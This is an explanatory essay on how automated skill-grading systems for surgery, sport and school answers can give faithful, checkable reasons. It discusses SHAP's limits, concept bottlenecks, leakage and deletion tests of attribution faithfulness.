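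Some counterfactuals are physically impossible. Average speed is path length divided by time, so the candidate's 4 metres in 150 seconds is about 27 millimetres per second. If the model also uses average speed, software that changes each measurement separately might propose 3 metres in 120 seconds at 27 millimetres per second, but 3 metres in 120 seconds is 25 millimetres per second. Other changes are possible but make bad advice. The candidate might get under 120 seconds by tying a careless knot, and she would pass if the model used no measurement of the knot.

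### Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem

The two slow-or-long models are an example of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each measurement, each measurement's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each measurement along the path from the baseline to the case.

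Suppose a candidate uses her share for time to work out whether a longer time would raise or lower the output. Let a be her chance of being right if the output rises and b her chance if it falls, in each case for the model on which she does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

a + b ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each. The theorem applies to any class of models that can represent certain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

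The reason is easiest to see in a model with only one measurement, where completeness forces the share to equal the output minus the average output. If the model penalises both rushing and dawdling, a candidate who rushed and one who dawdled might each get a share of 0.3 towards a fail, though one should slow down and the other speed up. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the candidate fixed and change it further away, which lets them give the share any value.

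The theorem describes a worst case. It does not cover linear models, and networks trained on real data may behave more regularly than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also measured average performance. For one family of very simple curves, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used the shares to predict whether raising a measurement would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the measurement at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

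SHAP can also fairly be defended as a way to account for the gap between one output and an average, not to predict the effect of a change. People do use it for such predictions, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A candidate who reads "time: 0.5" is likely to make a similar inference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change would do by making it and running the model again, many times if necessary.

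### Credit for a measurement that played no part

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant measurement, meaning one that no abductive explanation contains. In a grading version of one of their small logical examples, a model passes people on exercise A if they make few grasps, and on exercise B if they are quick. A candidate does exercise A quickly but with too many grasps, and fails. Her time is irrelevant because the model ignores time on exercise A.

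Let the output be 1 for a pass, and let every combination of exercise, grasps and speed be equally common in the baseline. The base value is 0.5. The Shapley values are −0.25 for the exercise, −0.375 for the grasps and +0.125 for the time, which add up to the fail:

0.5 − 0.25 − 0.375 + 0.125 = 0

The candidate would conclude that her speed had counted in her favour. Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite error, where a relevant measurement gets a share of zero. They compared SHAP's estimates with exact Shapley values on models simple enough to compute the exact values, and the two almost never ranked the measurements in the same order.

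A later paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), warns that using Shapley values in high-risk decisions will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important features and give weight to unimportant ones. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the 2023 experiments used yes-or-no measurements and a baseline in which every combination was equally common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also acknowledges that the original approach does not scale beyond a few features.

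Changing the baseline also partly solves the problem in the grading example. The +0.125 for time comes from people in the baseline who did exercise B, so time gets exactly 0 if the baseline contains only people who did exercise A. But to choose this baseline, an assessing body would already have to know that the model treats the two exercises differently, and it may be relying on the explanation to find that out. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score that is always zero for irrelevant measurements. It requires a list of every abductive explanation, which is hard to compute for a complex model.

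### Measurements that move together

Slow surgeons often also have long instrument paths, and such correlations make it unclear how to fill in the missing measurements. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using replacement values typical of recordings that share the candidate's values in S. SHAP software commonly simplifies the calculation by treating the measurements as independent and drawing the replacements from any recording.

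The two versions can give different reasons. Suppose a model uses only time, and path length rises in perfect step with time. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, knowing the path length is as good as knowing the time, so the two split the credit equally, and the candidate is told that path length affected the grade even though the model never used it. If the software assumes the measurements are independent, time correctly gets all the credit. But the software then has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a very long path in a very short time, and a complicated model may behave strangely on those. The second version is still the better choice for an assessing body that wants faithful reasons, because it depends on how the model uses its inputs, not on how those inputs are correlated.

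*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that ordinary attribution can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that dividing the output among groups of inputs can work. A grading model could therefore report one share of the grade for time, path length and smoothness together. This explanation would be less specific, but also less likely to attribute the candidate's grade to the wrong measurement.

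In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) computed 25 measurements from the hand movements of 16 surgeons in 98 robotic prostate removals, and trained a model to tell certified proctors from other surgeons. Leaving out jerk, a measure of how abruptly movement changes, lowered the area under the curve by only about 0.01, because jerk was closely correlated with time and path length. A small share for jerk may therefore mean only that other measurements carry the same information.

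The full model scored 0.89 when the same surgeons could appear in training and testing, but 0.57 on new surgeons, where 0.5 is chance. Ueki and colleagues conclude that it had partly learned the habits of individual surgeons. They ranked the measurements with an importance score rather than SHAP, and the top one was the number of speed peaks per second in the left hand. A model using only this measurement scored 0.87 on new surgeons. The ranking helped to find this measurement, but only the test on new surgeons revealed that the full model was recognising people, because all 25 measurements in the list sounded plausible.

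### "Lyapunov exponent" as a reason

*Explainable Machine Learning Using EMG and Accelerometer Sensor Data* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) applied SHAP and LIME to skill grading. Twenty-six novices, residents and expert urologists sutured, tied knots and transferred pegs while sensors at 12 muscle sites on their arms recorded muscle activity and acceleration. The best classifiers put more than 72% of performances in the right skill group. The Lyapunov exponent, the correlation dimension and approximate entropy were among the measurements that mattered most.

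A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two similar stretches of movement become different. In an earlier study with the same number of participants and sensors, Soangra, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of surgical skill using machine learning with optimal wearable sensor locations*, computed it by finding, for each moment, another moment at which the arm was moving in nearly the same way. They then followed the distance d between the two over a time t. The exponent is roughly the rate at which this distance grows:

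λ ≈ (1/t) · ln[ d(t) / d(0) ]

The claim that a candidate's exponent was high is checkable, because an engineer with the acceleration data and the study's settings could recompute the value. But neither the candidate nor an examiner could see it in a video, and knowing it was high would not help her much. Experts in the 2026 study had lower exponents than novices but higher entropy, so she would have to, roughly, make her movements diverge more slowly while also making them less regular. Zia and Essa had tried approximate entropy on the opposite theory, that experts move more predictably. They measured the robot's motion rather than the surgeon's arm, which may explain the difference, but a trainee can hardly be expected to work this out. The measurement is more useful to researchers, who can investigate what experts do differently and perhaps describe it in terms a surgeon would understand.

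### Completion time in ExpOS

Most of the measurements in *ExpOS* are easier to understand. Papo, Smoller and Laufer (2026) trained it on 221 videos of trainees doing three open-surgery exercises: suturing, knot tying and fascial closure (sewing up the tough layer beneath the skin). Software reconstructed 21 joints in each hand and tracked the tools. A network processed these positions frame by frame, using attention weights to mark important moments, and combined the result with summary measurements such as completion time, average speed and the proportion of time the forceps were still. Its scores correlated with the examiners' at 0.78 for fascial closure, 0.68 for knot tying and 0.62 for suturing. These estimates are imprecise because each test set held only about 22 videos. The 95% interval for suturing runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

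Papo and colleagues used SHAP to find which summary measurements affected the score. In fascial closure, completion time had the largest effect, with shorter times raising the score. In suturing, the stillness of the forceps had the largest effect, followed by completion time. In knot tying, a fast right hand with low acceleration raised the score.

A trainee can understand these reasons, but the SHAP values cover only the summary measurements, while the score also depends on whatever the network found in the frame-by-frame positions. The baseline was the full set of videos for each exercise, so a trainee's time counts as good or bad relative to the other trainees, not to a standard of competent surgery. Papo and colleagues do not report whether the attributions are faithful or how well completion time alone would predict the examiners' scores. The second result would be useful for fascial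 closure, because if completion time did nearly as well as the network, an assessing body could grade by time alone and explain every grade exactly.

### Trial number on a surgical simulator

Attributions can expose a shortcut if the shortcut is one of the named inputs. Loukas and Prevezanou (2025), in *Assessment of Training Progression on a Surgical Simulator Using Machine Learning*, trained models to judge how far 23 medical students had progressed on a virtual-reality simulator. The inputs were the simulator's measurements, such as path length, number of movements and economy of movement. One model distinguished attempts in the first half of training from those in the second with 97%, 95% and 84% accuracy on three exercises.

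In a harder version with three stages of training, Loukas and Prevezanou also tried adding the trial number, a count of the student's attempts. Accuracy for the same type of model rose from 76%, 81% and 67% across the three exercises to 89%, 93% and 83%. SHAP assigned the trial number more than half of the total importance in one exercise and more than 70% in the other two. Because the labels came from the order of the attempts, the trial number nearly determines the label without measuring any skill. An examiner who saw this list would know at once that something was wrong, but she would have no such warning if a network had picked up the same information from an unnamed pattern in the sensor data.

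Loukas and Prevezanou compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one measurement among the test trials and records how far accuracy falls. The two methods largely agreed on which measurements mattered. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods share a weakness. Shuffling breaks the links between correlated measurements, as SHAP does when it assumes independence. The rankings were also averages over many trials, so the top-ranked measurement may have had little to do with one student's result.

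### A readable model for selecting pilots

In *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several types of model to tell pilots from novices. Twenty-three pilots from China Eastern Airlines and 23 novices flew a circuit in a virtual-reality simulator that recorded their eye movements and the aircraft's motion. The researchers left out one instructor, then tested each type of model on each person in turn after training it on the other 44.

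The most accurate model, a support vector machine, was right for 42 of the 45 people (93.3%). It is hard to interpret, so Ke and colleagues also examined a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, which was right for 40 (88.9%). They describe the difference as accuracy lost in exchange for interpretability, but a difference of two people is too small to show that the decision tree is less accurate. Both percentages are probably a little too high, because the researchers compared many combinations of methods and settings on the same 45 people.

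The tree uses five measurements, including the share of time spent looking at the altitude indicator, the ground speed one second before landing and the rudder input eight seconds before landing. A rejected applicant with her flight log could follow the tree's questions, without needing SHAP or LIME, to see which answers led to "novice" and which would have led to "pilot". She could still object that the tree had learned to recognise current airline pilots rather than beginners who would make good pilots.

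## Grading in steps that a person can redo

A rejected applicant can follow the pilots' decision tree because its yes-or-no questions are the whole calculation. The flight simulator had already logged the named measurements that the tree uses. A surgical video doesn't come with measurements such as the number of grasps, so an equally readable grading model needs an extra stage that finds these facts in the recording. This kind of model, called a concept bottleneck, first predicts named, human-readable facts and then computes the grade from those facts alone.

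### Recounting the grasps

Let x be the recording and g the fact detector, usually a neural network. A second function f, which may be a written rule or a small trained model, turns the k detected facts into a grade:

ĉ = g(x) = (ĉ_1, …, ĉ_k)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Since f never receives the recording, two clips with the same facts must get the same grade. An examiner who finds that fact j is wrong can put in the correct value c_j and work out the grade again:

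ŷ′ = f(ĉ_1, …, c_j, …, ĉ_k)

Suppose the only fact is the number of grasps, and f is the rule that three or more grasps mean "low skill". For the candidate's clip, the detector reports four grasps, at 3, 9, 16 and 24 seconds. At the 16-second mark, she sees that glare on the metal made the jaws seem to open, though they never let go of the needle. An examiner agrees and strikes out that grasp. The count falls to three, and the grade is still "low skill". She then challenges the grasp at 24 seconds, where the jaws brushed the needle without closing on it, and the examiner strikes it out too. With two grasps left, the grade becomes "competent".

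She could have worked out before appealing that she needed both corrections. If the rule marks a candidate down for L or more grasps and the detector counts n, she needs n − L + 1 successful challenges. She couldn't get this number from an importance map or a list of Shapley values, because nobody can correct one entry and recalculate the grade.

A recount can also go against her, because an examiner who watches the whole clip may find a fifth grasp that the detector missed. The assessing body should therefore decide beforehand whether an appeal can add grasps as well as remove them. It also needs a definition of a grasp that settles cases like the brushed needle. Both problems are familiar from other kinds of appeal, and surgeons can argue about them without knowing anything about neural networks.

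### The skating score sheet

Figure skating has long published its working. Officials give each jump, spin or step sequence a base value for difficulty, and judges add or subtract a mark for execution. Under the rules in force in 2014, the judges also marked five qualities of the whole programme, such as skating skills and interpretation. Leaving aside penalties, the score for a short programme was

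score = Σ_i (b_i + e_i) + m · Σ_j p_j

where b_i is the base value of element i, e_i its execution mark, p_j the mark for quality j, and m a factor of 0.8 for women and 1 for men. At the 2014 European Championships, Viktoria Helgesson's triple toe loop had a base value of 4.10 and an execution mark of −1.30, so it earned 2.80. Her seven elements came to 26.49 and the five qualities to 26.06, for a total of 52.55.

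In *IRIS*, Matsuyama, Kawaguchi and Lim (2023) built a model that fills in this sheet from video. One network summarises each half-second of the performance, and another labels it as part of a jump, a spin, a step sequence or a transition. The second network tends to split the programme into too many segments, so the software looks up how many jumps the skater planned and keeps only that many jump segments, choosing the longest. Further networks predict an execution mark for each element and a mark for each of the five qualities, and the software calculates the rest of the sheet by addition.

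On 30 test videos, IRIS's scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with the judges' scores, compared with 0.615 for the best opaque model. Most of the gain came from the base values, which the researchers copied from the official result sheets. Without them, IRIS reached 0.617. Matsuyama and colleagues treat the base values as known before the performance, but the sheets list the elements that skaters actually performed, so officials had already settled part of the score. With so few videos, the true correlation for the version without base values could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the opaque models' figures come from their own papers. The safest conclusion is that this experiment detected no loss of accuracy from scoring in readable steps.

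Ten practising skaters tried the system. On a seven-point scale centred on zero, their average rating of how well they understood the scoring rose from −0.85 when they saw only the total to 1.05 when they saw every mark. Everyone saw the simplest version first, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. Seeing the marks did not change how much the skaters agreed with the score, but it let them dispute specific marks. One skater thought that a triple loop had lost too many points, and still wondered how the system had arrived at the marks for the five qualities even after seeing them separately.

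That skater had found the weak point, which is that an execution mark of −1.30 is a judgement and IRIS gives no facts to support it. A judge can replace the mark with her own and add up the column again, but she cannot prove that the network's mark was wrong in the way that the candidate could prove that the jaws never opened. It would help to know how far the skater had turned before landing. The International Skating Union has been testing a six-camera system that measures jump rotation, height and distance, according to Malay Mail's *Figure skating brings in AI to track jumps, spins amid judging controversies* (2026). The system is meant to help the officials who decide whether a skater completed a jump.

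### Rules for a dive

A diving grader that Okamoto and Parmar presented in 2024 starts from facts that a person can check. It is neurosymbolic, meaning that neural networks turn the video into symbols, such as the diver's pose, and small programs apply rules to those symbols. It then produces a report in words and pictures on what the diver did well and badly. A diver who lost points for bent knees can look at the picture and see whether their knees were bent.

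In the survey *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment*, which shares an author with the diving grader, Yin, Parmar and colleagues (2025) argue that rules make it possible to trace how each feature affected the score, whereas a model fitted to past scores may pick up shortcuts. Even with rules, someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a big splash or a crooked entry, and a diver can accept every fact in the report and still dispute the deductions.

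It is hard to judge how much accuracy is lost by grading in steps that a person can redo. *FineCausal* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares scorers on a collection of 3,000 dives and reports rank correlations with the official scores of between 0.68 and 0.94, but the comparison leaves out Okamoto and Parmar's grader. Han, Zhou and colleagues object that this grader's design identifies faults without explaining why they lead to failure. That explanation matters to a coach, but a diver contesting a score mainly needs to know which faults the grader counted.

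### Correcting one fact in a written answer

AnalyticScore, the scoring system that Kim and colleagues built to show that their four principles were practicable, applies the same design to short school answers. A language model reads a batch of pupils' answers and lists up to 15 statements that an answer might contain. For each new answer, a language model labels every statement as present (2), partly present (1) or absent (0). It repeats the labelling until one label has come up three times, and the software discards any reasoning it wrote along the way. A small statistical model then adds up one learned weight per statement:

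η = Σ_i w_i,label(i)

The answer gets score j if η lies between the thresholds θ_j and θ_j+1.

One of the exam questions asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. In an example with invented weights, a pupil earns 0.9 for a full statement about pandas' diet, 0.3 for a partial one about koalas and nothing for pythons, a total of 1.2. If a score of two points requires a total of 1.5, she gets one point. A teacher who decides that the koala statement was complete can replace 0.3 with 0.8, which raises the total to 1.7 and the score to two points.

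The labels themselves can be wrong, so Kim and colleagues asked seven people, most of them experienced teachers, to label 150 pairs of answers and statements. A small open model, trained to imitate a larger commercial one, agreed well with the majority, scoring 0.90 for science, 0.72 for informational reading and 0.81 for literature, where 1 is perfect agreement. It did badly on the label "partly present", scoring between 0.17 and 0.26 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is again perfect. Pupils therefore have the most reason to challenge half-credits.

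AnalyticScore's average gap to the best opaque model is 0.06, with gaps of 0.04 in science, 0.08 in informational reading and 0.09 in literature. This order would make sense if science answers are easier to break into separate statements, but ten questions are too few to establish a difference between subjects. Kim and colleagues suspect that adding up weights is also too simple for some questions, where the value of one statement depends on another.

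### From sentences to sensor data

Kim and colleagues suggest that in a simulation, patterns in a person's sequence of actions could replace the statements. For the needle clip, almost everything before the final sum would have to change.

A rubric would have to supply the list of facts, as EASE already does for needle handling, because the list could no longer come from the candidates' own words. The labels "present" and "absent" would also have to change. They suit a statement that a pupil makes once, but a surgeon may grasp the needle four times, and the order or duration of events may matter. Each detected fact would need a count or a measurement, and a time stamp so that an examiner could find it. Someone would also have to mark grasps in many recordings to train the detector. A language model can recognise a paraphrase without this preparation, but it would have no sentences to compare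 in a table of 76 motion measurements.

The small amount of data is another obstacle. Fifteen statements with three labels each require 45 weights, and JIGSAWS has only 39 usable suturing trials to estimate them from. An assessing body could use fewer statements, or ask surgeons to set the weights. The final step would then need no training data, and candidates who disagreed with a weight would know whom to ask about it.

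### Concepts that no one named in advance

Marking events by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use software to find concepts instead. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, which learns them from unlabelled recordings.

ConceptTime first trains a forecaster to predict each reading from the readings before it. For each of the C measurements, the forecaster gives an expected value μ and a variance σ², which is small when the forecast is confident. The surprise at time t is

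s_t = (1/C) Σ_c ½ · [ ln σ²_c + (x_c − μ_c)² / σ²_c ]

where x_c is the actual reading. With one measurement, an expected value of 10 and an actual value of 14, the surprise is 8 if the variance was 1, but only about 1.9 if the variance was 16. It is highest when a confident forecast turns out wrong, which often means that one kind of movement has given way to another.

The software cuts the recording into segments of 8 to 40 readings, at points where surprise is high. On the da Vinci robot's log, these segments would last from about a quarter of a second to 1.3 seconds. The software summarises how each segment's readings compared with the forecast, using 165 numbers for a log with 76 measurements. It then sorts the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, which serve as the concepts. Finally, a small transformer, a network that uses attention, classifies the recording by how close its segments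 are to each cluster.

The table shows the percentage of recordings classified correctly when all the training labels were available.

| Task | ConceptTime | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities, from a phone's motion sensors | 88.9 | 97.3 |
| Seizures, from brain recordings | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Sleep stages, from brain recordings | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| Average of ten other datasets | 71.8 | 75.4 |

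The drop ranges from zero to about eight percentage points and is largest for the phone-sensor task, the named task with data most like a surgeon's motion data. None of the named tasks involves grading skill.

A candidate could do very little with these concepts. If her letter said that segments 7, 12 and 19 belonged to concept 5, an engineer with the forecaster and the clusters could confirm it. The candidate could ask to compare her segments with the training segments nearest to the centre of concept 5, but this might mislead her, because ConceptTime groups segments by how predictable they were, not by how they look. Abeywickrama and colleagues show segments with visibly different shapes in the same group and present this as an advantage. They also acknowledge that each concept's meaning depends on how people interpret it after training.

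ConceptTime's grades are also hard for the candidate to correct. She could overturn a grasp because whether the jaws let go of the needle doesn't depend on the model, but nothing outside ConceptTime determines whether a segment belongs to concept 5. If a surgeon named that cluster "hesitation", the candidate might deny having hesitated, but winning the argument would not change her grade because the calculation doesn't use the name. Even with the right concepts, she could not do the transformer's arithmetic on paper.

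An assessing body could use one feature of ConceptTime as it stands. If a recording's segments lie far from every cluster, the software can flag the recording as unlike anything in its training data and leave it to an examiner. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this distance measure a fidelity score, but it shows how well the concepts fit the recording, not whether an explanation is faithful. They also report deletion tests, which are relevant to faithfulness.

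### Measured angles in gymnastics

The most developed system of this kind in use is gymnastics' Judging Support System (JSS), which the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), now World Gymnastics, has been developing with the Japanese company Fujitsu since 2017. FIG's *AI Description* separates the system into two parts. A deep-learning model finds the gymnast's joints in the camera images, and a program written from the Code of Points, the sport's rulebook, uses the joints' movements to identify the element performed. At the 2026 World Championships in Rotterdam, the images came from four cameras and the measurements included hip and knee angles and the arch of the trunk, according to OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026).

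FIG has been rewriting its rules so that a measurement can settle whether a gymnast has met them. Its men's gymnastics newsletter *MAG NLT#02* (2025) sets out what happens when a gymnast bends his body in the Winkler, a release move on the horizontal bar that he should perform with his body straight.

| Bend of the body | Deduction | Does the element count? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30° | 0.1 | Yes |
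| More than 30°, up to 45° | 0.3 | Yes |
| More than 45° | 0.5 | No |

JSS recognises which element a gymnast performed, and a human jury decides the deductions. Judges first used the system on every apparatus at the 2023 World Championships, according to *Gymnastics Judge's Helper*. FIG's *MAG NLT#01* (2025) announced that JSS would do more to support the jury that decides difficulty. According to FIG's *Element Recognition Criteria*, the system's output is now available for every men's and women's apparatus at the World Championships, and officials consult it when they have blocked a score or when a team files an inquiry.

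An inquiry is a gymnast's main chance to have a score changed. Otherwise, FIG's *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028* generally allows changes only for errors involving time, lines or bonuses. The time limit for an inquiry is strict, so a coach has to decide almost at once whether to challenge a score. According to Down To Earth's *AI is coming to Olympic judging*, an inquiry at the 2024 Olympics raised Jordan Chiles's score by 0.1 and moved her into the bronze medal position, but the Romanian team objected that her coach had missed the one-minute deadline by four seconds.

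Several gymnasts complained about JSS in Rotterdam, and most of their complaints concerned the rules. The British gymnast Harry Hepworth lost 0.4 of difficulty because his vault counted as tucked instead of piked. He accepts in Bermudez's *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics* that he bent his legs, and explains that he did it to land safely. The Canadian Ellie Black lost 0.6 when her straight-body vault counted as piked. She believed that officials had used JSS to measure her hips, according to EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal* (2026). She argued that an imperfect straight position should bring a deduction for form, not turn the vault into a different one. Both could make these arguments because they knew which fact had lost them the points. But Carlos Yulo, whose score fell for the same vault as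 Hepworth's, thought his position was piked, and a published angle could help settle that dispute.

Near a sharp limit, a small measurement error can change the grade. Marks & Clerk's *AI-assisted Judging Potentially To Make Its Olympic Debut In 2028* (2026) points out that the human eye cannot tell 44° from 46°, but a camera system also makes errors. If those errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°, a gymnast whose body actually bent by 44° would be measured at more than 45° about 16% of the time, and his Winkler would get no credit. FIG describes the angles as more accurate than the eye but publishes no margin of error with that claim. If the margin were known, FIG could protect gymnasts by withholding credit only above, say, 47°.

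Anyone can read the judging criteria, but a coach with a phone cannot measure a hip angle to within a degree. Mynavi News' *JSCと富士通、体操選手の動きを骨格認識AIで分析する共同研究を開始* (2026) reports that Fujitsu and the Japan Sport Council began a research project in November 2026 that gives Japan's national team the measurements during practice and compares them with the criteria. Those gymnasts can find out before a championship how well their positions meet the criteria. A team without the system can check the rule that turned its gymnast's angle into a score, but it has to trust that the angle was measured correctly.

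### Extra information in the facts

A concept bottleneck explains a grade only if the named facts carry no information beyond what their names suggest. Leakage occurs when the detector passes on other information under a fact's name. Suppose a builder trains the detector and the grading step together to match examiners' grades. The detector might learn to output 2.8 grasps for clips from one hospital and 3.2 for clips from another. Both appear as "3" in the candidate's letter, but the grading step can use the decimals to identify the hospital and lower its trainees' grades.

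Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If an examiner confirms that there were exactly three grasps and enters 3.0, she removes the hidden signal along with the error, so the grade may change even though the stated number of grasps has not.

Information theory sets a limit on the damage. If H is the hospital, and the grade depends on the recording only through the facts, then

I(H; ŷ) ≤ I(H; ĉ)

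where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The grade cannot reveal more about the hospital than the facts do. Rounding the count to a whole number before grading leaves little room for a hidden signal, and a fixed rule such as "three or more" leaves even less. Builders can also train the detector only on grasps that people have marked, so that it never learns from the grades. An auditor can look for leakage by rounding the facts and checking whether any grades change.

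ConceptTime's forecaster and clusters are built without the labels, so Abeywickrama and colleagues call it immune to leakage. This is nearly right, but the labels had some influence on the concepts, because they chose the number of segments and the kinds of summary by checking which gave the best classification. More importantly for grading, a concept can identify a person even when the labels played no part in forming it. If one surgeon pulls the suture in an unusual way, a cluster may form around that motion, and the classifier can then use the cluster as a shortcut to the surgeon's usual grade.

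### When the fact detector is opaque

The network that finds the grasps is as hard to understand as one that grades the whole clip, but its output is easier to check. If it reports a grasp at 16 seconds, anyone can check the clip at that moment, whereas people can disagree about whether a performance shows "low skill". A detector that had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the jaws would report grasps that never happened, and candidates would notice.

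This defence depends on how well people can verify the facts. They can verify a grasp, but a hip angle of 46° is harder to verify, and they can hardly verify IRIS's execution marks at all. IRIS split its videos at random, so performances by the same skater could be in both the training and the test sets. Its networks may therefore have learned some skaters' usual marks, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score sheet.

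Candidates also have no reason to report errors in their favour. If the detector misses more grasps at hospitals with poor lighting, trainees there will pass more easily and nobody will appeal. The assessing body has to find such errors itself by having people count grasps in a random sample of clips from each hospital. Two hundred clips would estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

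Detectors still make many errors, as Deo and colleagues found for needle repositions. Replacing the last step with a readable rule would let people see the miscounts but would not reduce them. An assessing body that adopted such a system today should expect many successful appeals.

### What the rubric leaves out

Experts often notice things that no rubric lists. For example, a surgeon may handle the needle in two grasps, at the right angle and depth, and still worry an experienced colleague. A model that grades only from named facts cannot reflect that worry in its grades, but an opaque network trained on the colleague's grades might.

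Sports officials have not resolved this either. Under the current Code of Points, the difficulty jury decides by "gymnastics sense", but in a later newsletter FIG promises to keep defining "technical mastery" and to build the definition into JSS. In skating, the International Skating Union's director general told Reuters that judges could concentrate on artistry while cameras handled the technical side, according to Malay Mail.

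An assessing body could divide the work in the same way by having an examiner rate "flow of operation" and entering that rating as another named fact. The candidate would then know that this part of the grade was a person's opinion and could ask for a second opinion. This would take some of the examiner's time, but less than grading the whole performance.

If the body wants to automate that part too, it can add an opaque correction r to the score from the facts and cap its size:

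score = f(ĉ) + r(x), with |r(x)| ≤ B

If f(ĉ) is more than B away from the pass mark, the facts alone decide the result, and the candidate can check it as before. Suppose the pass mark is 20 and B is 1. A candidate with 17 points from the facts fails whatever the network adds, so her letter can truthfully leave the network out. For a candidate with 19.5 points, the network's adjustment may decide the result. The body can identify all such candidates and send their recordings to an examiner.

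## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Testing whether an importance map or a list of Shapley values describes what the model did requires experiments on the model. Agreement with examiners' marks measures only whether the explanation is plausible. The usual experiments involve deleting parts of the recording, scrambling the model, retraining it, or planting a cue in a known place. Several studies in 2026 found that these tests can also mislead. Two stronger approaches use proofs, but so far they work only on small models.

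### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes parts of the recording one at a time, starting with the part the explanation ranks highest, and measures the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

An engineer might cut the 30-second needle clip into five six-second segments. The table shows the model's probability for "low skill" as she removes the segments, first in the order the explanation ranks them and then in a random order.

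| Segments removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. With n segments and outputs p_0 to p_n, it is

A = (1/n) · [ (p_0 + p_n)/2 + p_1 + … + p_(n−1) ]

The area is (0.5 + 1.15)/5 = 0.33 for the explanation's order and (0.5 + 2.2)/5 = 0.54 for the random order. The smaller area means that the explanation found segments whose removal affects this model's output more than removing randomly chosen segments does.

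One random order is a weak comparison, because it might be unusually good or bad. The output depends only on which segments are missing, not on the order they were removed in, so 2⁵ = 32 versions of the clip are enough to calculate the area for all 120 possible orders of the five segments. If the explanation's order has the smallest area, an order picked at random would have had a 1 in 120 chance of doing as well. With thirty one-second segments there would be over a billion versions, and the engineer would have to sample orders instead.

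An insertion test instead starts with an empty recording and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists two related measures, the drop in output when only the top-ranked parts are missing and the drop when only they remain. It also lists a check of whether the shares add up to the output. Some methods, such as Shapley values, pass this check by construction, so passing does not show whether each share is right.

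Deletion can undervalue a faithful explanation when the evidence is redundant. For example, suppose a model counts grasps and outputs 0.9 for three or more and 0.1 for fewer, and four of the five segments contain one grasp each. The best possible map ranks those four above the empty one. As segments are deleted in that order, the output goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, for an area of 0.34. But three in five random orders give the same area, and the average over all orders is 0.40. An engineer who expected a gap like the one in the first example might reject this map, even though no other map could score better.

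Like an importance map, the test also leaves open which measurements inside a segment mattered.

### A blank is a movement too

There is no natural way to remove a segment from a robot's log. If the engineer overwrites a segment containing a grasp with zeros, an instrument tip that was 10 centimetres from the origin seems to jump there in a thirtieth of a second, at 3 metres per second, while the velocity columns read zero. Nobody moves like that, and the model has never seen it in training. Its output may then fall because of the zeros rather than the missing grasp. Cutting the segment out instead shortens the clip, and a model may score shorter clips higher regardless of their content.

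*CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, replaces the removed segment with a straight line between the readings on either side, which avoids artificial spikes at the edges. However, the hand then appears to move in a straight line at constant speed, which is smoother than any real movement. A model that gives smoother movement higher grades might therefore raise the grade whichever segment the engineer replaced.

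Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) ran the broadest benchmark of these choices for time series in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. They tested 12 attribution methods with 23 kinds of replacement on five network designs and five datasets. The most faithful attribution method and the most suitable replacement both varied across these tests. The right replacement depended on the data and on what the network had learned to rely on, which a tester seldom knows beforehand. The size of the segments mattered less.

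In early experiments, an unsuitable replacement sent a network's probability from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, regardless of which readings were altered. With such a replacement, the output on the needle clip would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 at the first deletion and stay there. The area would be 0.18 for every deletion order, so although 0.18 looks far better than 0.33, it would not show that one order was better than another.

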